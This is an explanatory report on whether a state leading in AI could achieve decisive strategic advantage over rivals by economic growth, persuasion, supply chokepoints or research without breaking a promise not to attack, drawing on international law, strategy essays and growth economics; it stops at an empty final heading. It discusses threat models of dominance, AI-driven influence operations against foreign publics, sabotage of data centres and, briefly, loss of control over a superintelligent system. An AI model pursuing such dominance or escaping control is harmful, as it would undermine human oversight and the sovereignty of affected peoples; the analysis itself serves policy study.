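# Non-military routes to decisive strategic advantage left open by bans on AI attack

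## What a promise not to attack forbids, and what it leaves open

A no-attack commitment is a state's promise, binding on its AI systems, not to use force or destructive cyber operations against the other parties. The idea is part of a debate about how to keep the peace between states building very capable AI, chiefly the United States and China. Many people in that debate worry that the leading state could use its AI to overpower the others, and that its rivals might strike first to prevent this. A promise not to attack addresses the military part of the worry, but researchers disagree about whether a leader could become dominant without breaking it.

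Two rival states that each rely on AI for defence and research would like to know what goals the other's systems have, but neither can find out. A modern AI system is a neural network, a huge set of numbers (its weights) that are adjusted in training until the system performs well. Nobody can reliably work out the system's goals from those numbers. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, a rival would have to confirm both that the AI systems it knows about lack the ability or the inclination to crush it and that there are no highly capable systems it doesn't know about. Tools for checking a known system are at an early stage, and ruling out hidden ones might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the whole country. A system could also change after it passes inspection, because anyone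 who has the weights can cheaply undo the training that taught it to refuse certain requests.

So the two states settle for a promise about conduct. The victim can observe a missile strike or a wrecked power station, even if it struggles to prove who was behind a cyber operation. The states could have their developers write the promise into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system is meant to behave. Patell and Guest suggest including respect for other countries' sovereignty in these documents, and a ban on attack would be a narrower clause of the same kind. Training sometimes fails to make a system follow its specification, so the clause would be more a signal of intent than a guarantee, and a rival might not believe it.

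### What counts as an attack in law

The obvious source for a definition of "attack" is the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) obliges members to refrain from the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most states treat only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, so in their view a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to respond with arms. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force triggers the right of self-defence.

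Neither article mentions economic pressure, and the drafters left it out deliberately. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Brazil's delegate proposed adding "the threat or use of economic measures" to Article 2(4), and the drafting committee rejected the proposal. *Elements of 'Use of Force'* (Pobjie, 2024) recounts how states resumed the argument while drafting the General Assembly's 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration. Many newly independent states said that economic pressure could be as dangerous to them as armed force. They argued that the conference had rejected Brazil's amendment because the word "force" was already broad enough to cover economic measures. Their opponents replied that Brazil would hardly have proposed the amendment if that were so. Yugoslavia's delegate, according to a United Nations meeting record, called the whole historical argument irrelevant because the Charter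 was a constitutional act with a value of its own.

The 1970 declaration did not settle the dispute. Pobjie concludes that the drafters' choice in 1945 should govern, because the text is ambiguous and no later agreement resolves it. Pobjie also notes that scholars today overwhelmingly take "force" to mean armed or physical force.

In those debates, opponents of the broad reading warned that if economic pressure counted as force, the right of self-defence would expand too. Some of its supporters also worried about this. The objection matters a good deal for AI. If an AI-rich rival were rapidly outgrowing a state, a broad definition of attack could give that state a legal case for war over a trade policy. The narrow definition avoids this, but it doesn't prohibit economic dominance.

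Article 41 of the Charter supports the narrow reading by listing "complete or partial interruption of economic relations" among the measures short of armed force that the Security Council may order. States also impose sanctions without the Council, and *Sanctions and the International Constitution* (Gkagkatsis, 2025) describes the legal status of economic coercion as ambiguous. A naval blockade is much more clearly a use of force. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists the blockade of another state's ports by armed forces, and Pobjie infers that states regard the listed acts as uses of force. A government therefore uses no force when it refuses to sell chips to its rival, but it does if it sends warships to stop shipments of the same chips.

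Economic pressure can still break a separate rule, the prohibition of intervention. The 1970 declaration recalls a duty to refrain from "military, political, economic or any other form of coercion" against another state's independence or territory. CCDCOE's *Cyber operation against the power grid*, a worked case from NATO's cyber defence centre, applies a two-part test. The act must bear on something the victim is entitled to decide for itself, such as its foreign policy, and it must be coercive, meaning that it is intended to compel a change, whether or not it succeeds. An export ban meant to make a rival change its foreign policy could plausibly meet both parts of the test. Growing rich would not, because it compels nobody. The victim of a non-violent intervention may respond with countermeasures or sanctions, but not with force. A no-attack commitment that simply copied Article 2(4) would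 omit the rule against intervention, though that rule would still bind the parties as general law.

A promise not to attack still permits a great deal. Companies from the leading state may buy the rival's firms if the owners will sell. Its government may withhold exports of chips or AI services. It may also campaign for the sympathy of the rival's voters and officials, perhaps with AI systems that argue better than people do, and such persuasion is hard to call "coercion". Its laboratories may invent things the rival cannot match. None of these actions is force under the Charter, however large the effect.

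### Cyber operations and dormant malware

The line is much less clear for cyber operations. The usual starting point is the Tallinn Manual, a study by international lawyers that NATO's cyber defence centre launched. Under its test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would count as one. Blowing up generators by remote command clearly meets this test, but there is dispute over operations that break nothing.

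Most governments have not taken a detailed position on when a cyber operation counts as force, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*, an essay by the lawyer who directed the Tallinn project. Some of those that have would count operations that cause no physical damage. Norway holds that digital sabotage of a state's banking system may amount to force. Denmark takes a similar view of an operation that makes a financial system malfunction and causes significant economic damage. France goes further and says that a cyberattack causing significant economic damage could be an armed attack, which would permit an armed response. Supporters of this wider view argue that disruption should count as force if it is serious enough to affect a state's security. CCDCOE's *Use of force* gives the objection that political and economic coercion can also affect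 a state's security, and the Charter's drafters declined to ban those as force.

Under the wider view, crippling a rival's banks with malicious code may count as force, but doing them equal harm through financial sanctions does not. A leader that wanted to stay within a no-attack commitment would therefore have a strong reason to prefer sanctions.

Malware that has not yet done anything is even harder to classify. CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its partners assessed that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was positioning itself inside the networks of American critical infrastructure so that it could take disruptive or destructive action in a major crisis. Chung (2018), in *Nation-States and Their Cyber Operations in Planting of Malware in Other Countries*, explains that a state that wants the option of shutting down a rival's grid in wartime has to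 plant its code in peacetime, because a software flaw that lets it in today may be repaired tomorrow. He calls the legality of planting such code "an unsettled issue".

*From Silent Infiltration to Strategic Risk* (Iheuwa, 2025) compares a bomb found inside a power plant, which most people would call an imminent armed attack, with dormant code that could do the same damage, which lawyers would usually treat as espionage or a breach of sovereignty. Iheuwa proposes that breaking into nuclear command systems, national power grids or water purification plants should itself be a prohibited use of force, whatever happens next. Current law does not go nearly that far. In an example from CCDCOE, a state's intelligence service gains hidden control of a power company's computers and then blacks out homes for days, without causing physical damage or injury. It is doubtful that even the blackout counts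 as a use of force, and no separate rule protects critical infrastructure.

A commitment that bans "destructive cyber operations" would forbid triggering destructive malware but probably not planting it. This is a serious gap, because whoever secretly controls a rival's grid has leverage even before using that control. The parties could name certain systems as protected, as Iheuwa suggests, but they would then have to find intrusions and establish who made them. He recommends independent technical verification before anyone classes an intrusion as a use of force.

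### When an advantage is decisive

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition, which requires the leading actor to have "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Patell and Guest take their definition from forthcoming work by Coates, in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and sustain the position indefinitely.

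The definitions differ on whether the advantage must last. Bostrom's does not explicitly require it to. In the late 1940s only the United States had usable atomic weapons, and some senior American officers favoured a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, treats this episode as a close parallel to being first to superintelligence. If those officers were right that the United States could have won such a war outright, it arguably met Bostrom's definition for a few years. But it could not keep its advantage without acting, and it lost that advantage when the Soviet Union built its own arsenal.

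The definitions also differ on what the winner gets. "World domination" suggests ruling other countries, but a state can secure its preferred outcomes without governing anybody if its rivals give way on every question that matters, even while keeping their own parliaments and armies. Patell and Guest's definition is therefore more useful for peaceful routes, which are unlikely to end with one state formally ruling another. It is still a demanding standard. Patell and Guest doubt that such an advantage is possible at all, partly because the holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, and they report that Coates thinks it unlikely.

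For rival states, then, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to secure its preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position. A peaceful route to it is decisive on its own only if three conditions hold:

1. The leader prevails on matters that the rival holds vital, such as its territory, its form of government or its ability to defend itself.
2. The rival cannot later undo the result, for instance by catching up or by finding other suppliers.
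3. Neither force nor the threat of force does the work.

Suppose the leader cuts off the rival's supply of advanced chips, and the rival drops a territorial claim to get them back. If the rival builds its own chip industry over the next ten years and then revives the claim, the export ban was powerful but not decisive. Or suppose the leader's economy grows to many times the size of the rival's, and the leader spends part of the proceeds on missile defences and drones. If the rival gives in after seeing how many there are, the weapons decided the outcome even though nobody fired them.

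The drone example points to a weakness in the promise, which bans using arms but not acquiring them. Article 2(4) also covers threats, but lawyers understand a threat as an express or implied promise to use force if another state refuses a demand. An arsenal with no demand attached is hard to fit under that description. pimpale argues that a decisive advantage need not involve war but will usually be backed by the possibility of war. Patell and Guest add that research done with AI could produce technologies that could crush a rival without further help from the AI, so a promise that binds only AI systems would not cover their use. Wealth may therefore work through fear even when every party keeps its word, and it will often be hard to tell how much of a concession was due to wealth and how much to fear.

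### Four peaceful routes

Forethought's essay raises the possibility that the leading country in AI could win a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, with no aggression and no breach of international norms. Patell and Guest mention something similar in a very different spirit. For them, an America that uses AI to "outgrow and out-innovate its adversaries" is the attractive alternative to an America that tramples them. The same conduct can look like restraint to the leader and like defeat to the rival. It could take four main forms:

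- Economic growth: the leader's economy expands so much faster than the others that they can no longer compete with it or do without it.
- Persuasion: the leader's AI systems win over the rival's public or its leaders, who then choose what the leader wants.
- Control of supply: the leader holds chokepoints, steps in a supply chain or network that few suppliers control and that others cannot soon replace, and it decides who gets access.
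- Research: the leader discovers and invents so far ahead of everyone else that its rivals come to depend on it for essential technology.

How close any of these routes is depends on what AI can do, which in late 2026 is changing month by month. The strongest systems work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 this was about an hour, and Pimpale describes the progress as exponential. AI also writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so a lead in AI already helps to produce better AI. American companies have the strongest public models, and the best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months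 behind. However, METR's tasks largely involve software, so they are a poor guide to how quickly AI could build factories or win over another country's voters.

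## Four views on whether a peaceful AI lead can be decisive

Researchers disagree about how far these peaceful routes would take a leading state. Some think it could win outright. Others think nuclear-armed rivals could hold out. A third group thinks those rivals would go to war before the leader's advantage became decisive, and a fourth asks whether the leader could prevent such a war by promising more than just not to attack. Most of these writers were debating whether the United States should race China to build the most capable AI, so applying their arguments to a no-attack commitment takes some inference.

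### A leader could win without attacking anyone

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought argues from economic growth:

1. Once AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on creating more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger.
2. A country or bloc that starts with more than half of the world's output can therefore pull further and further ahead, if it will put up with a temporary loss of output while it cuts its dependence on everyone else.
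3. Countries that are behind usually catch up by copying, but a determined and well-coordinated leader could prevent this.
4. The leader could therefore end up, quite peacefully, producing nearly all of the world's output.

Forethought is tentative about these conclusions and sets aside the question of whether other countries would intervene by force. It is least sure about copying. To prevent copying, a government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad, which would make the country poorer for a time. In the scenario the essay considers most likely, the United States and its allies extend their existing export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Even if they came to produce most of the world's goods, it would take a separate argument to show that they could get their way with a nuclear-armed rival.

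An older argument starts from a lead in research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, first made it in 2019 and restated it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021). "DSA" means decisive strategic advantage, and a "soft takeoff" is roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Kokotajlo argues that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country thirty years ahead of its competitors could plausibly have taken over the world. In a soft takeoff, a lead of about four months to three years should therefore be enough, depending on the speed, and technology projects often have leads of that size today.

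The leader would keep its lead by hoarding its own discoveries while using everyone else's public ones, so it would always have the most ideas to work with and make the fastest progress. Kokotajlo expected espionage to do less damage than it did in the Industrial Revolution, when spies had decades to steal from a whole economy. Now they might have a few months or years to get into one corporation.

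He later found a mistake in this. A lead measured in ideas can grow while the same lead measured in time shrinks. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 50 ideas a year, so they need two years to catch up. If AI makes everyone ten times faster, the rivals discover 500 ideas a year and can catch up in about ten weeks. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars accelerating onto a motorway, with a strong wind behind both supplying 90% of the acceleration. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly. He concludes that a leader responsible for only a small part of the world's progress would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead through a soft takeoff as to stretch a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

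Kokotajlo withdrew the argument but kept part of its conclusion. He still thinks shorter leads would suffice when progress is faster, and that a single corporation with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be far enough ahead. When a reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, he answered "Maybe". If it does, a general speed-up would hurt the leader much less than his correction implies.

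Some people would welcome a decisive lead if democracies held it. The best known is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whose 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* calls for a coalition of democracies. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024), Amodei wants this coalition to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without a military equal. This version relies on military strength, so it is not a peaceful route even if the coalition never attacks anyone.

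A later Amodei essay comes closer to the persuasion route. Semafor reports that he argues democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* quotes him as favouring the use of AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A no-attack commitment might well permit that, though the target could call it unlawful intervention.

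Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets a more modest goal, a lead of 12 to 24 months for democracies in the most capable AI. The company wants the United States to tighten its chip controls and stop Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It argues that a lead in computing power compounds because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI then helps build its own successors. The lead would let democracies shape the rules for AI and negotiate with authoritarian states on favourable terms. But Anthropic also says that there is no point at which either side has conclusively won the contest, so it claims less than a decisive strategic advantage. The company has a commercial interest in the controls it recommends, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

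### No peaceful lead is decisive

The political scientist James Fearon makes the case against in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state whose nuclear forces can survive a surprise attack can destroy some of its attacker's cities, however badly its army is doing. AI is unlikely to take this ability away.
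2. Such a state can resist coercion of any kind over something it holds vital, by raising the risk of nuclear war.
3. Greater wealth and better technology therefore don't give the leader control of the rival's territory or government.

A leader could therefore be immensely rich and still fail to get what it wants on the matters its rivals care about most.

Fearon also doubts that a lead in ideas quickly becomes a lead in anything else. If an AI system produced a brilliant design for a drone swarm, somebody would still have to build the factories, and the armed forces would have to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people with different goals and knowledge. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever state reorganises its defence industry best, which depends more on its society and government than on its AI. Karl Mueller,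 another contributor to the collection, expects major economies and armed forces to take more than a few years to integrate AGI after it arrives.

Katzke and Futerman say that if AI spreads through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, other states would probably have time to adopt it themselves and keep up militarily. Even Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and more widely. Forethought, by contrast, expects AI to take over physical work as well, and thinks that physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks. If so, far fewer decisions would have to wait for people, and the delays Fearon describes would protect rivals for a much shorter time.

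The nuclear argument does not apply to a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on its behalf. Fearon also makes an exception for what he calls mind control. If AI could quickly persuade huge majorities of people to believe whatever its owner wanted, he thinks little could be done. He considers this fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead.

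Nuclear weapons protect a state from demands, but an AI leader may not make any. It could simply grow until its rival's economy no longer matters to anyone else. The rival could threaten war to stop this, but it would be the one starting the crisis, and missiles would not make its own industry more productive. Whether a country in this position has lost anything vital depends partly on what it values.

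### Rivals would go to war first

Some writers think that a decisive lead is possible in principle but that nobody would be allowed to reach it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, give the best-known version:

1. A state with vastly more powerful AI would threaten its rivals' survival, whether it kept control of the AI or lost it.
2. States put their survival first, and they can find out a good deal about each other's AI projects by spying.
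3. Large data centres are easier to sabotage than to protect.
4. Rivals would therefore disable a project that was heading for dominance before it got there.

They conclude that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They criticise proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) for assuming that China would put up with a lasting imbalance.

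Katzke and Futerman make a related argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself. They grant the two assumptions that people who favour racing need: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions imply three dangers.

A race to superintelligence risks war, because if superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have strong reason to attack the project. The leader could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race them. It could try to hide the project, but the electricity and hardware required would make that hard. Or the rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that implies a race so close that nobody could spare time for safety.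 Secrecy doesn't solve the problem either, because rivals keep pace if their spies can get in and have more reason to use force if they can't.

The other two dangers would remain even if nobody attacked. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. The few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their own citizens as over foreigners, which would make a coup far more likely.

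Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman think both states would prefer mutual restraint. In their illustrative figures, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too (10 rather than 2), but a state that expects its rival to race should race (1 rather than 0). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. The two states mainly need confidence in each other, and Katzke and Futerman think a system for verifying restraint could provide it.

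This conclusion holds only if winning the race is worth much less than mutual restraint. That is plausible for a race to superintelligence that carries all three dangers. It is less plausible for a leader that is just growing faster than everyone else, because the leader would find growth attractive even if it had to pursue it alone. The payoffs for peaceful dominance may be closer to those of a prisoner's dilemma.

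It is also unclear how far either argument applies to peaceful dominance. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from a general technological lead, which they say the United States can pursue without racing. Hendrycks and colleagues encourage states to strengthen their economies with AI, and they want rivals to spare data centres that only run consumer services. Neither work claims that economic growth by itself would provoke an attack.

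The best support for extending the argument is a footnote in which Katzke and Futerman consider a leader that gradually gains a military advantage. They think this is unlikely to work, partly because the losing states would see the outcome coming and could respond with force or espionage long before it arrived. A state that saw itself falling behind economically could respond in the same way if it expected to lose everything in the end. It might also be unable to tell economic AI from military AI, since a system that speeds up research in general would speed up weapons research too.

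In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller treats rivals' beliefs as the deciding factor. Two of the four capabilities he says enthusiasts expect from AGI are not weapons: explosive economic growth that shifts the balance of power, and information tools that could "reprogram adversary political systems". Leaders who expected AGI to bring either one might consider a preventive attack, even if they were wrong. But he also says that China's leaders may have no interest in attacking. They might let the Americans reach AGI first and copy the results, expecting to make better use of them.

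### The leader could promise more than not to attack

Patell and Guest also worry about preventive war, but they think that the leader may be able to make it less likely. In their terms, a state "tramples" another if it uses its advantage to undermine that country's survival. They examine how the United States could credibly commit itself not to trample anyone. They don't claim that this is the best option, only that it is plausible enough to be weighed against the others, and they suggest that it may be easier than it looks:

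1. A rival's willingness to go to war depends on how likely it thinks it is to be trampled.
2. Rivals are probably unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one against them.
3. The United States therefore doesn't have to remove their fear completely. It only has to keep the fear below the level at which they would fight.
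4. No single measure is likely to achieve this, but several together might.

Patell and Guest acknowledge that a fine or a loss of reputation that looks serious today could look trivial to a state that has since become far richer and stronger than all others. Governments also change, and the prospect of dominance might change what a government wants. Spending money now to show good intentions proves little, because an aggressive government would gladly spend as much to avoid a war until it was ready to dominate. A penalty that applies only if the promise is broken works better in principle. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it trampled a rival. But the penalty would have to outweigh the gains from dominance, which might be enormous. Patell and Guest think their measures would probably not fully reassure rivals who were certain that the United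 States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against them.

A promise not to trample anyone would be broader than a promise not to attack, because it could also cover acts like AI-designed influence operations. But it wouldn't limit a country's AI lead. A country could keep the promise and still grow until it produced most of the world's goods.

Other proposals would limit the lead. Patell and Guest mention deliberately preserving an international balance of AI capabilities, an option they attribute to Hendrycks and his co-authors. Kokotajlo has since moved in this direction. *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence that he wrote with many others, envisages the United States and China being extremely open with each other about their AI research to prevent a race, according to a podcast by the legal publication Lawfare. Such openness would make it much harder to hoard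 ideas in the way his 2019 argument described.

### Which views fit together

Forethought's argument and that of Hendrycks and colleagues are compatible. Forethought's analysis leaves out interference by rivals, but if a lead would be decisive when left alone, rivals have a reason to interfere with it. Someone who accepts both arguments should expect a war or a deal before anyone becomes dominant. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the coalition strategy associated with Amodei even from the coalition's own point of view, calling it "fundamentally flawed" and against American security interests.

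Fearon and Forethought disagree less than they seem to. The leader in AI could outgrow everyone else and dominate the countries that have no nuclear protection, yet still be unable to change the government of Russia or China. It would then lack a decisive strategic advantage, though the difference might matter little to the countries it dominated.

Fearon's view is harder to reconcile with that of Hendrycks and colleagues. If nuclear weapons already guarantee a state's survival, it has much less reason to risk a war over its rival's AI. Both views could be partly right if leaders misjudge the situation, because states might then fight to prevent dominance that nobody could have achieved.

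Patell and Guest can accept most of what the others say, because they are trying to reduce rivals' fears whether or not those fears are justified. They mainly disagree with Hendrycks, who has argued elsewhere that states cannot trust their rivals not to use superintelligence against them. They reply that he overlooks that trust can be built deliberately.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to stop any state from seizing a monopoly on advanced AI, but a no-attack commitment would forbid destructive cyber operations and strikes on data centres. If they are right, the commitment would take away the trailing state's best means of stopping the leader, so that state would have good reason to refuse it or to break it later.

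The remaining disagreements come down to six questions:

- Do leads compound? Anthropic thinks that more computing power leads to a durable advantage. Kokotajlo's correction suggests that a general speed-up shortens leads, and Forethought thinks that the answer depends on whether the leader can prevent copying.
- Do persuasion and dependence amount to control? Fearon expects AI propaganda to confuse people more than it converts them. Forethought points out that a country with more than half of the world's output could largely set its own terms of trade, but a favourable trade deal is a long way from deciding who governs the other country.
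- Do research leads last? A leader that can keep secrets, and can turn ideas into products quickly, might stay ahead. One that can't will be paying for its rivals' research.
- Can nuclear-armed states hold out? Fearon thinks so. Hendrycks and colleagues list possible inventions that could weaken nuclear deterrence, such as ways of tracking submarines or much better missile defences, and a peaceful research lead might produce them.
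- Would rivals fight over a lead that involved no attack and no obvious weapon? The arguments for preventive war mostly assume a military threat.
- Can states agree to limit an advantage? Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about verifying a ban on superintelligence projects because these would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. Neither is true of an economic lead.

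## Whether one economy could outgrow all the others

Countries' economies have mostly grown exponentially in recent history, by a roughly constant percentage each year. Two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. American output is about eight times British output today, and if both grew at 3% a year for a century, it would still be about eight times as large.

Under superexponential growth, the percentage itself rises as the economy gets bigger. A large economy therefore grows faster than a small one, and its share of the total keeps rising. Davidson's essay for Forethought illustrates this with a simple equation:

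Y(t) = Y0/(1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant that is the same for every country. An economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so an economy twice the size has twice the growth rate. Suppose two economies start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.0005. The larger one initially grows at 3% a year (0.0005 × 60) and the smaller one at 2%.

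| Year | Larger economy | Its growth rate | Smaller economy | Its growth rate | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 3% | 40 | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 4.3% | 50 | 2.5% | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 7.5% | 67 | 3.3% | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 30% | 100 | 5% | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 300% | 118 | 5.9% | 98% |

The larger economy's share of output changes little for twenty years and then rises quickly. Most of the rise comes from the acceleration in growth. If the growth rates had stayed at 3% and 2%, the larger economy would have had only 67% of output in year 30.

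Four months after year 33, the formula divides by zero and the larger economy's output becomes infinite. This happens because the formula assumes that growth keeps speeding up in proportion to output forever, which no real economy could do. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of human population in *Doomsday*. They calculated, half in jest, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, for most of history better farming led to more people rather than richer people, and a bigger population had more ideas. That changed in the last century or so, when women in most of the world had fewer children even as living standards rose.

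The leader needs enough acceleration before growth levels off, not infinite output. In the example, the larger economy passes 90% of total output soon after year 31, when it is 16 times its original size. If the two had started at 51 and 49, the larger one would have to grow almost 200-fold to reach 90%. A bare majority is therefore a much weaker starting point, because the economy may run into physical limits before it gets there.

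### Why AI might make growth speed up

A country can use its output to build more machines, but not more workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that the scarcer input limits output, so rich countries have had to grow by making each worker more productive, at about 2% a year. If machines could do everything workers do, including making more machines, growth would depend on how many new machines each machine could build in a year. If that number stayed fixed, output would grow exponentially, and probably much faster than today. If research also raised the number, growth would become superexponential, so the stock of machines might double in one year and triple in the next.

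Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy that always needs some natural resource in fixed supply, such as land. Growth then stays exponential in the long run, though AI could still make it more than ten times faster if land accounts for 5% of costs. This matters a lot for rival states, because if they all grow exponentially at the same rate, their shares of world output don't change, however fast they grow. A country could still gain share by starting first. If the United States, with about 25% of world output, grew at 30% a year for five years while everyone else grew at 3%, it would end up with just over half. But it would stop gaining once the others were growing as fast.

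Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, work out when growth would keep accelerating. In their model, progress in one field of research helps research in the others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if this feedback is strong enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, with AI doing all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the economy reached infinite output within six years. Davidson was more cautious in an earlier report for Open Philanthropy, where he called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain".

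### Why many economists expect bottlenecks

Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870, even as electric light, antibiotics and the internet arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises work by the economist Charles Jones, gives the example of computing. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the economy has kept growing at roughly its old rate.

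Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, attributes this to "weak links". Computers can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to speed up only when machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how much AI could raise output. It treats production as a set of essential tasks, so plenty of one makes up only partly for a shortage of another. If AI became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The paper sets σ at 0.3 and assumes that cognitive work makes up a third of the economy. If AI became infinitely good at that work, output would rise by just under a fifth. If only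 the United States had this technology, its share of world output would go from 25% to about 28%.

The gains are much larger if AI does more of the tasks. With 95% of tasks infinitely automated, the same formula multiplies output by about 3.6. A country that started with 25% of world output, and alone got this boost, would end up with a little over half. Its growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5% of tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year, so its lead wouldn't keep growing. Output would also come to depend on how many workers a country has, so if the technology spread, the most populous countries would benefit most.

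Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. It reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The blogger Bayesian Investor replies in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) that even this scenario is too slow, and expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040.

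Others have suggested particular bottlenecks. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that if there is even one essential physical task that machines can't do at any price, the economy will keep needing people however much computing power it has. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking the AI's work could be the last bottleneck, even if AI does 99% of everything else. It also reports the economist Daron Acemoglu's much lower forecast that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.53% in total over ten years.

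These disagreements are mostly about timing and about whether machines will ever do the last few essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti accept that growth explodes if machines do those tasks. Davidson and his co-authors accept that bottlenecks matter, but argue that they don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. AI's recent progress in software and mathematics doesn't settle these disagreements, because in Jones and Tonetti's model AI can be superhuman at both while work such as building and nursing still limits growth.

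### Trade

The 60–40 example assumes that countries don't trade with each other. Countries that trade share the benefits of each other's size, so in practice the bigger trading bloc grows faster. If the United States, with 25% of world output, stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing the rest. Once it has that, it can refuse any trade that would help the others keep up.

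Forethought thinks one economy could outgrow all the others combined. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output. The United States might pass half alone through its lead in AI, and so might China if it took the lead, especially if building superintelligence required a huge amount of industrial construction. Davidson says that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. This comparison only makes sense for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times the current American share of 25% would be 200%. The ratio is now about 1 to 3, and multiplying it by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73% of world output.

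The eightfold figure is generous. The economic historian Angus Maddison's *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D.* estimates Britain's share of world output at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700 and 9.1% in 1870. The rise is eightfold only if it is measured from 1500, long before the first steam engines. From 1700 to 1870 it is about threefold. An equivalent rise today would give the United States about 53% of world output, a bare majority.

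Britain, the first country to industrialise, also failed to keep its lead, and it never came close to producing half of the world's output. According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, other countries had begun to copy Britain's Industrial Revolution by the late nineteenth century, and the United States had overtaken it in income per person by the beginning of the twentieth.

### Self-sufficiency

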